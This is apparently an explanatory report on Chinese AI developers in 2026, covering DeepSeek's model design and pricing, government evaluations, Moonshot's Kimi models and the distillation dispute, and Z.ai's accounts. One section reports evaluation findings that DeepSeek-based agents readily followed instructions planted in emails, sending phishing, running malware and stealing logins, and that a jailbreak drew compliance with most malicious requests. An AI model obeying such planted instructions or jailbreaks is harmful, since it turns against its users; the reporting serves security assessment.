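SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on chips. This is consistent with the $5.6 million figure, which is roughly what a competent laboratory would pay to repeat the final training run once it knew the method. The chip spending is closer to the cost of developing that method. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with American companies' entire budgets, which made DeepSeek look far cheaper than it was.

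### Why the models are cheap to run

DeepSeek reduces computation mainly through a design called mixture-of-experts. In an ordinary network, every parameter is used to process every token (a word or part of a word). In a mixture-of-experts network, each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, leaving the rest inactive. Computation therefore depends on the number of active parameters, but the model still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters.

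| Model | Released in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | April (preview) | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4 Pro | April (preview), August (official) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| V4.1-Flash | September | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a separate memory | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |

The number of active parameters also provides a check on the $5.6 million. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, each H800 had to average about a third of its rated speed at 16-bit precision. That is normal for a large training run, so the claim is at least physically plausible.

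The other major use of computing resources is attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a document twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. The model also stores a record of each earlier token in a key-value cache, which takes up scarce memory on the chip.

V4 reduces both costs with sparse attention, which works like this:

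1. The model merges the records of several neighbouring tokens into one.
2. A small, cheap component called an indexer scores the merged records for relevance to the current token.
3. The model runs full attention only on the highest-scoring records and on the most recent tokens, which it keeps unmerged.

Some layers in V4 instead compress the records much more heavily and then attend to all of them. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro with a million tokens of context needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at roughly 2% of what a standard design would need.

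V4.1-Flash goes further by processing input and output differently. Most input tokens go through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, and the upper 20 take their long-range records of the input directly from the output of layer 20. Output tokens go through all 40, so about twice as many parameters are active for them. The design suits agents, which spend much of their time reading code, documents and the results of their own earlier steps. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4 Flash's, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte.

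DeepSeek passes some of this saving on in its prices. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rereads the same 500,000 tokens 100 times. This costs $0.15 on V4.1-Flash at off-peak rates, compared with $25 on Claude Opus 5, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 on Kimi K3. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is due to engineering, because DeepSeek may be selling below cost and its rivals may be earning large margins. But the weights and design are public, so other companies can check the memory savings themselves.

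### V4 and CAISI's test

DeepSeek was fairly candid about V4. Its technical report put V4 Pro three to six months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated in May that the gap was about eight months. The newsletter ChinaTalk also wrote, in *DeepSeek V4*, that the gap felt larger than DeepSeek said.

The two estimates differ less than they seem to, because DeepSeek's covers only reasoning benchmarks, while CAISI's covers five domains. DeepSeek says that in an internal evaluation of agentic work, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about seven months old, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, then about five months old. By DeepSeek's account, V4 Pro was therefore five to seven months behind on agentic work, which isn't far from CAISI's figure.

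CAISI's scores show where V4 Pro was weak. Each score is the percentage of tasks a model solved at the highest reasoning setting CAISI tested for it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
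| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro is close to the best American model in mathematics and science, and far behind in cyber, abstract reasoning and the private software test. (Its cyber score is an estimate from a subset of the 285 challenges.)

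The software scores are good evidence that V4 Pro is weaker than GPT-5.5, but poor evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to benchmarks more than OpenAI did. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public benchmark and only 44% on the private one, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained for the public test. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%. A harder test would also produce this pattern, because it separates models that an easier test bunches together.

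CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that performed much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. V4 Pro's price was higher for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75) but lower for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and much lower for cached input, so which model is cheaper depends on the task. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failures.

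The result reversed CAISI's September 2025 finding that an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model at the time, for similar performance. DeepSeek has since changed its prices and is phasing out V4 Pro, so the 2026 comparison is out of date too.

CAISI tested the April preview. DeepSeek released the official version, V4-Pro-0813, in August and reported a score of 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities*. Claude Fable 5 scored 88. The gap was wider on the Artificial Analysis index, which covers much more than terminal work. The official V4 Pro scored 53 points, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher*, ten fewer than Claude Opus 5 and seven fewer than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.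 DeepSeek's result may be accurate, but it shows near-parity on only one kind of task.

### CAISI's 2025 findings on security and censorship

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, covered R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. Besides capability and cost, it tested security, where DeepSeek's models did badly.

In an agent-hijacking attack, someone tries to turn an agent against its user by planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models tested, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

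A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking result matters most to an ordinary business, because an attacker could turn the business's own agent against it. The jailbreaking result matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. NIST's announcement gives the hijacking and censorship results only as ratios, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurred.

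DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested here. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation reported only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether V4 Pro is any harder to hijack or jailbreak than they were.

### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek made much bolder claims for V4.1-Flash in September. It says in the technical report that the model matches closed frontier models on "the vast majority of benchmarks" and can complete more than 95% of real-world tasks. The 95% figure depends on which tasks count as real-world.

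DeepSeek reports parity on agentic benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. It concedes a gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge, and a clear overall gap in work with images. Users could test these claims themselves, as DeepSeek again published the weights.

Independent results have been less favourable. The early third-party evidence that Franzen reports points to good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top three in SuperCLUE's November ranking, according to HK01's headline. The best Chinese model in that ranking was 12 points behind Google's, so DeepSeek's model, presumably V4.1-Flash, trailed Google's by at least that much.

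The way DeepSeek trained the model may explain part of the difference. It used established methods for the later stages of training and says that all the substantive changes were in the data, with automated systems generating large numbers of practice tasks for agents. This practice probably helps most on benchmarks that resemble the tasks. It can't explain everything, though. Before any of that practice, V4.1-Flash's base model already beat V4 Pro's by 5% to 10% on held-out tests, meaning tests kept out of training. (DeepSeek ran these itself.)

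Tools raise V4.1-Flash's score on Humanity's Last Exam even more than they raise Kimi K3.1 Pro's. The scores below are from OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of models from three Chinese developers.

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash | 36.8 | 63.9 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 7.3 |

V4.1-Flash is almost 20 points behind when it has to answer from memory. With search and code execution it is level, since a lead of 0.3 points on about 2,500 questions could easily be due to chance. This pattern is unsurprising because DeepSeek had already found that V4 Flash did worse than V4 Pro on knowledge tests because it was smaller, and a model that knows less has more to gain from looking things up. Search can also find the benchmark's questions and answers online, unless the tester blocks those pages.

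For someone choosing a model for office work, the score with tools probably matters more, because the model will have them. The score without tools better measures what a model can recall and work out unaided, which matters more in research, where there may be nothing to look up.

It is not certain which version earned these scores. DeepSeek released an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October and claimed that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*. OhmyNews doesn't specify the version, but it reports that DeepSeek beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where DeepSeek had conceded a gap in September. The October update would explain the contradiction, but so would a mistake by OhmyNews, in which case the exam scores also deserve less trust.

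### V4.1-Pro

DeepSeek had not released V4.1-Pro, the larger model it has promised, by early December 2026. The newest entry on its release list in early November was the October update of V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026), and no report of a V4.1-Pro release had appeared by 2 December.

The best-known evidence about DeepSeek's ability is weak. On 8 November 2026, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了*, a Chinese technology report, said that DeepSeek had begun limited testing of V4.1-Pro. It relied on a developer who runs a private set of 50 agent tasks. V4-Pro-0813 had passed 24, and the model DeepSeek was now serving as V4 Pro passed 32, the best result for any Chinese model. The report inferred that DeepSeek had quietly switched to V4.1-Pro.

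A more mundane explanation is DeepSeek's announcement that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro launched. A developer who asked for V4 Pro in November should have received V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek describes as the better model.

The improvement is also smaller than it looks. To pass a task, the model had to complete it three times in a row, and the two versions could complete about the same number of tasks at least once. If all the tasks were equally hard, raising the chance of success on each attempt from 78% to 86% would be enough to raise the pass rate from 48% to 64%. The gain in reliability is useful, but it isn't evidence of a new level of ability.

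### DeepSeek on the four criteria

DeepSeek meets the capability criterion, but it is no longer the leading Chinese developer. Moonshot and Z.ai were ahead of it on the Artificial Analysis index in August. V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in DeepSeek's new family, and V4.1-Pro could change the order.

DeepSeek has raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026, and the largest share will reportedly go to its own gigawatt-scale data centre, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Global Times cites earlier reports of a large site under construction in Inner Mongolia. On 16 November, the company limited free users' conversation length and daily use so that it could serve paying customers. OhmyNews attributes the limits to a lack of chips and data centres, a shortage the new funding won't ease until the chips arrive and the buildings are finished.

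DeepSeek's models are very widely used, but its customers aren't locked in. In the third week of November, DeepSeek accounted for 53.5% of the tokens processed by the ten most-used models on OpenRouter. Developers there can switch models easily and many choose by price, so this share could fall as fast as it rose. Other companies can also host V4.1-Flash, and on 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve the model on Huawei's chips, as IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速* reports.

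DeepSeek has influenced rules and safety practice mainly through R1, whose success led several rivals to publish their weights. The models that CAISI found easy to hijack and jailbreak in 2025 are also open-weight, so fixes in later versions don't reach copies people have already downloaded.

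## Moonshot AI and the dispute over distillation

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in March 2023 with two friends from Tsinghua University. He had earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and worked at Google Brain and Meta. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after his favourite Pink Floyd album. Moonshot had about 300 employees in 2026.

Moonshot is known for efficient engineering, but it also has a clear aim. Yang says his goal is AGI, and he has named three milestones: very long context, a world model that works across text and images, and a general architecture that can keep improving itself without human input.

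Moonshot's chatbot and its models are both called Kimi. In July 2025, the company published the weights of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. CAISI tested a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, that November and found it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. But it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and it trailed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks.

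### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and its weights ten days later. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes the released files, which show the model's layout. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every earlier token, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The other 24 can still look up individual earlier tokens. An earlier Moonshot model, 58 times smaller, has almost the same proportion of the two kinds of layer.

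Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but claimed that it consistently beat the other models tested. Blind tests by the evaluator Arena broadly support this. Developers in those tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see), and K3 tied with Sol in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

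K3 is only slightly cheaper to use than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that it averages $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with $1.04 for Sol. K3's token prices are much lower, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol, so it must use roughly one and a half to two times as many tokens for the same work.

K3.1 Pro, an upgraded K3, followed in late October. Moonshot used much more computing power for its post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or agent. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

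### The joint cyber assessment

K3 was much further behind on cyber capabilities. A week after its release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, against about 76% for the leading American models. The difference was greatest at the top of the scale, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that level on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and K3 on none.

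The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step network attack that UK AISI also used on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which normally block such requests from the public. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of task, so refusals don't explain its low scores. The capability gap also overstates the difference in what an ordinary user can get, because the public versions of the strongest American models refuse much of the additional work those models can do.

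UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. The evaluators also gave K3 its first foothold. They conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it access.

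Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and K3 uses so many tokens that the limit may have kept it from completing some steps. Neither problem much affects the score of 0 out of 41 on ExploitBench.

K3 could tie with Sol in Arena's general ranking and still be far behind in cybersecurity. Averaging scores across domains obscures such a weakness, particularly when an index includes few cyber tests. A government that wants to know whether a downloadable model makes cyberattacks easier needs the cyber result.

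### How distillation works

One explanation for this uneven profile is that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The technique is routine, and American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

In the classic form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Suppose the teacher gives "car" 70%, "van" 29% and "banana" 1%. Training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

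−Σ p(word) × log q(word)

Here p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's. The sum is smallest when p and q match, so a single example teaches the student that "van" was a reasonable choice and "banana" wasn't.

A company that uses Claude through an ordinary account receives only text. In effect, p is 1 for the word Claude wrote and 0 for every other word, and the student learns to predict Claude's text. Each example carries less information, so the student needs more of them. Reasoning traces, which a model writes before its answer, make up for some of the loss because they include the intermediate steps. American developers hide or summarise these traces partly for that reason.

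A developer can also use a stronger model to train its own without copying the stronger model's text. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, which supplies the reward signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that Z.ai used it to write and filter training tasks. The model being trained then produces its own answers, so this kind of help is probably harder to detect in the finished model.

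Distillation transfers reasoning well, at least where answers are easy to check. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

Distillation works less well for whatever the examples leave out. A student model can't learn an obscure fact from answers that never mention it, and transcripts of a teacher's successful work give the student little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that foreign developers don't replicate the full capabilities of the American models they distil, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to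 steal US AI technology* (2026).

Distillation transfers safeguards poorly. A student model trained only on helpful answers has no examples of refusals to learn from, and distillation can't copy the separate filters that a company such as Anthropic runs around its model.

### What the American side alleges

American suspicions first centred on DeepSeek. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made wider accusations that included Moonshot.

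Anthropic has published the most detail. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers. The table gives the number of Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each.

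| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

The September figures cover different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the developers. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, though Anthropic may have chosen a busy fortnight.

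Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. If this is true, someone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service could have unknowingly tested Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that any evaluator was misled this way, and since late July anyone with enough hardware has been able to rule it out by running K3 themselves.

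The US government took up the complaint in stages. Kratsios issued a memorandum in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of misusing Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

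On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies say Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train K2 and from Fable 5 to train K3.

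### How developers claim to detect it

A single request from a distiller can look like normal use, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and for groups of accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then tries to link the accounts to a company through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and tips from other firms. Anthropic says the request data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

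These methods will sometimes miss a distiller or flag an innocent customer. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A business that runs a large benchmark or processes thousands of similar documents can look a lot like a distiller.

### What the evidence supports, and the Chinese replies

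The evidence that Moonshot used Claude on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and its account is specific enough that an error would be embarrassing. But it hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders must take the attribution on trust. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it argues that the campaigns undermine export controls, which it supports.

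The evidence about how much Moonshot gained is much weaker. If each of the 23 million exchanges held 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total 230 billion tokens, or about 1.5% of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train K2. The exchanges couldn't replace pre-training, but they would be a very large supply of examples for the later stages. Claude's answers also couldn't have supplied K3's layout of layers, which Moonshot had to design and test itself.

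The claim about Fable is harder to assess. Anthropic's September report says the campaigns Anthropic had attributed were aimed at its Opus models, and that nearly all the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. It describes only one developer, Z.ai, as trying to distil Fable, and says Z.ai gave up. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but the two public accounts don't match on the allegation that matters most for K3.

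Parts of the advisory's case against DeepSeek also call for caution. According to SecureWorld, the agencies link the campaign to V3 and R1, but the targets they list include Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which all came out after the original versions of both models. Of the targets SecureWorld names, only the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have contributed to those versions. The agencies also object that the $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data, but that figure never included the cost of data.

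The agencies say that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns is a much weaker claim than saying that it directed them.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

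China's Ministry of Commerce had given a fuller answer in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations had no evidence behind them and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It didn't name any of those companies. American companies have built products on Kimi's published weights, but Moonshot's licence allows that.

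The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, which came out only in June. The short interval doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training, or older Claude models over a much longer period.

The charge of a double standard has some force in another respect. As Fortune (2026) points out, American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. This is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is not evidence about whether Moonshot did what Anthropic alleges.

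Alongside Beijing's denials, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened an investigation into the claims about Moonshot and DeepSeek after Anthropic's September report. The regulator may be more concerned about customers' data than about distillation. Anthropic says the forwarded requests included surveillance footage from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

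### Do weak cyber scores point to distillation?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the joint assessment's findings. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of coding but very little hacking. A model trained on it would roughly resemble K3.

The reasoning is plausible, but the result is evidence of distillation only if it would be less likely without it. At least three other explanations predict much the same scores.

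Cyber ability has been rising very fast. In CAISI's May tests, GPT-5.5 scored 25 points higher on a set of hacking challenges than Claude Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older. A developer four or five months behind in everything could easily be 40 points behind in cyber. The joint assessment compares K3 with the most cyber-capable American models, but it would be fairer to compare it with American models of its general level, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

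Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on cyber, by choice or for lack of resources. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), Moonshot says that it deliberately removed cyber data from the training of K3.1 Pro, and that the model then scored 81% on Moonshot's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without such measures. These are Moonshot's unchecked figures for a later model, and the 9.5-point drop is far smaller than K3's deficit on ExploitBench. But they suggest that a developer's choice of data can lower cyber scores while coding improves.

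The third explanation is how K3 was tested. The token limit and the limited set of tests probably made it look somewhat weaker than it is, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

The inference also conflicts with a claim in Anthropic's own research that a student model can gain dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If that is right, heavy distillation should have raised K3's cyber scores along with the rest. Anthropic gives no figures for the claim, so it isn't decisive, but a critic of Moonshot can't comfortably rely on both the claim and the inference.

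K3's cyber results are therefore very weak evidence of distillation. A better test would compare K3's scores on subjects that Claude's filters block, including some kinds of biology, with its scores on equally hard subjects that they allow. If K3 did consistently worse on the blocked subjects, and models from developers without access to Claude did not, the case for distillation would be much stronger.

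### Tighter defences

Anthropic now makes distillation harder by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace. With Fable 5.1, released in September, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of conversations that contain hidden reasoning, because attackers had used such edits to expose that reasoning. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

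Banning accounts has had limited success. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another. Stronger filters on one model can also push distillers towards a competitor's. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff abandoned Fable for Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The agencies therefore want American developers to share information about these campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise this or how the law would protect the companies.

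The agencies also recommend that developers give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, since a distiller who knew about the change could switch accounts. An ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

It is too early to tell whether the defences have slowed Chinese developers. Neither Tom's Hardware's nine-month projection nor the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index can show this conclusively. K3.1 Pro came out less than two months after Fable 5.1, so Moonshot could have collected much of its training data before the newest restrictions. Models that Chinese developers train mainly in 2027 will provide better evidence.

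### How significant Moonshot is

Moonshot meets the capability criterion because K3 and K3.1 Pro are among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, whether or not Moonshot used distillation to train them. Distillation matters more for predicting how good its next models will be. If Moonshot relies heavily on Claude, it could stay a few months behind the frontier while it has access, but would struggle to move ahead. Losing access would then hurt Moonshot more than it would hurt a rival that relied on its own research.

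Moonshot's finances have improved quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of over $20 billion, with Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among its backers. By October the valuation was about $50 billion. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports annual recurring revenue of more than $1 billion in August and a possible Hong Kong listing in early 2027. DeepSeek has raised far more. Moonshot's chip supply is also less secure than its funding.

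Moonshot also has some control over distribution. American companies including Cursor, Cognition and the legal software firm Harvey have built on its models. Its licence for K3 requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement that lets Moonshot take up to 30%. Companies that use K3 internally don't need one, TechInformed reports.

K3.1 Pro could matter more than K3 for safety practice, because removing dangerous material before training is one of the few precautions that may last once people have downloaded a model. Other open-weight developers could copy this precaution, but outside testers would first need to confirm that it works and that someone with the weights can't cheaply train the missing skills back in.

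## Z.ai and what a stock-market listing reveals

Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, Z.ai can't keep most of its finances private, because its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and CAISI describes it as the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Before the listing, the US government had put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. Its GLM (General Language Model) series dates back to March 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

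Before a company lists, it must publish a prospectus that covers its finances, owners, customers and risks. Afterwards it must publish results at least twice a year.

### Z.ai's accounts

The half-year figures below are from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). For full-year 2025, revenue is from China Daily (2026), losses are from Mo, Pan and Chen, and research spending is from Yicai's *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. The adjusted loss excludes mostly non-cash items, such as share awards to staff.

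| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 724 | 954 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 3,200 | 2,131 |
| Reported loss | 2,358 | 4,720 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752 | 3,180 | 1,964 |

CAISI converts the 2025 revenue to $105 million. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times that of a year earlier, which is the comparison Z.ai emphasises. It was 79% higher than in the previous six months, which is still very fast growth.

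Z.ai's main source of revenue has also shifted from installing models on customers' own computers (85% of revenue in early 2025) to selling access to models it runs itself (87% a year later). It now pays for computing each time a customer uses a model, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) fell from 50% to 26%.

Details like these can correct mistakes made by well-informed outsiders. In August, Interconnects repeated a report that Z.ai had reached $1 billion of annual recurring revenue thanks to a strong on-premises (installation) business. That business brought in only about $19 million in the first half of the year, so any such growth must have come from the cloud.

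The accounts also give some idea of the computing bill. On 30 June, Z.ai owed 1.43 billion yuan for computing services, one and a half times its revenue for the previous six months and about twice what it had owed at the end of 2025. It had also paid 1.24 billion yuan in advance for computing and other items, up from 116 million. Either suppliers can now demand money up front, or Z.ai is paying early to secure scarce capacity, or both.

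Z.ai doesn't publish its total spending on computing, but that spending must have about doubled in a year. Cloud revenue rose 28-fold, and Z.ai reports that cloud revenue per yuan spent on computing rose about 14-fold. Z.ai lists its reliance on outside computing suppliers among its main risks, and chip shortages have reportedly delayed some Chinese model releases.

Before the listing, Z.ai also disclosed that its five largest customers supplied 40% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, down from 62% in 2023. A group of founders and allied shareholders who had agreed to vote together held about 33% of the shares.

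Z.ai still doesn't disclose some information that matters for judging an AI developer. It says it serves customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but it doesn't say how many chips it trains on. It also doesn't break down research spending by model or show how much goes to safety.

Z.ai is more open with investors about its aim. It describes AGI as the sum of human intelligence, eventually able to produce original knowledge "on par with the theory of relativity". It plans to reach AGI through "Fully Self Training", in which each generation of GLM builds the training tasks and data for the next. Z.ai says this has already begun, and that GLM-5.3 helped its engineers write the software that runs a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash. It concedes that the process still needs many engineers.

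The same document warns of "substantial uncertainties" about whether anyone will achieve AGI. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Z.ai's researchers expect.

### How MiniMax lost $1.87 billion

MiniMax's reported loss for 2025 was almost 24 times its revenue, but most of that loss was not money it had spent.

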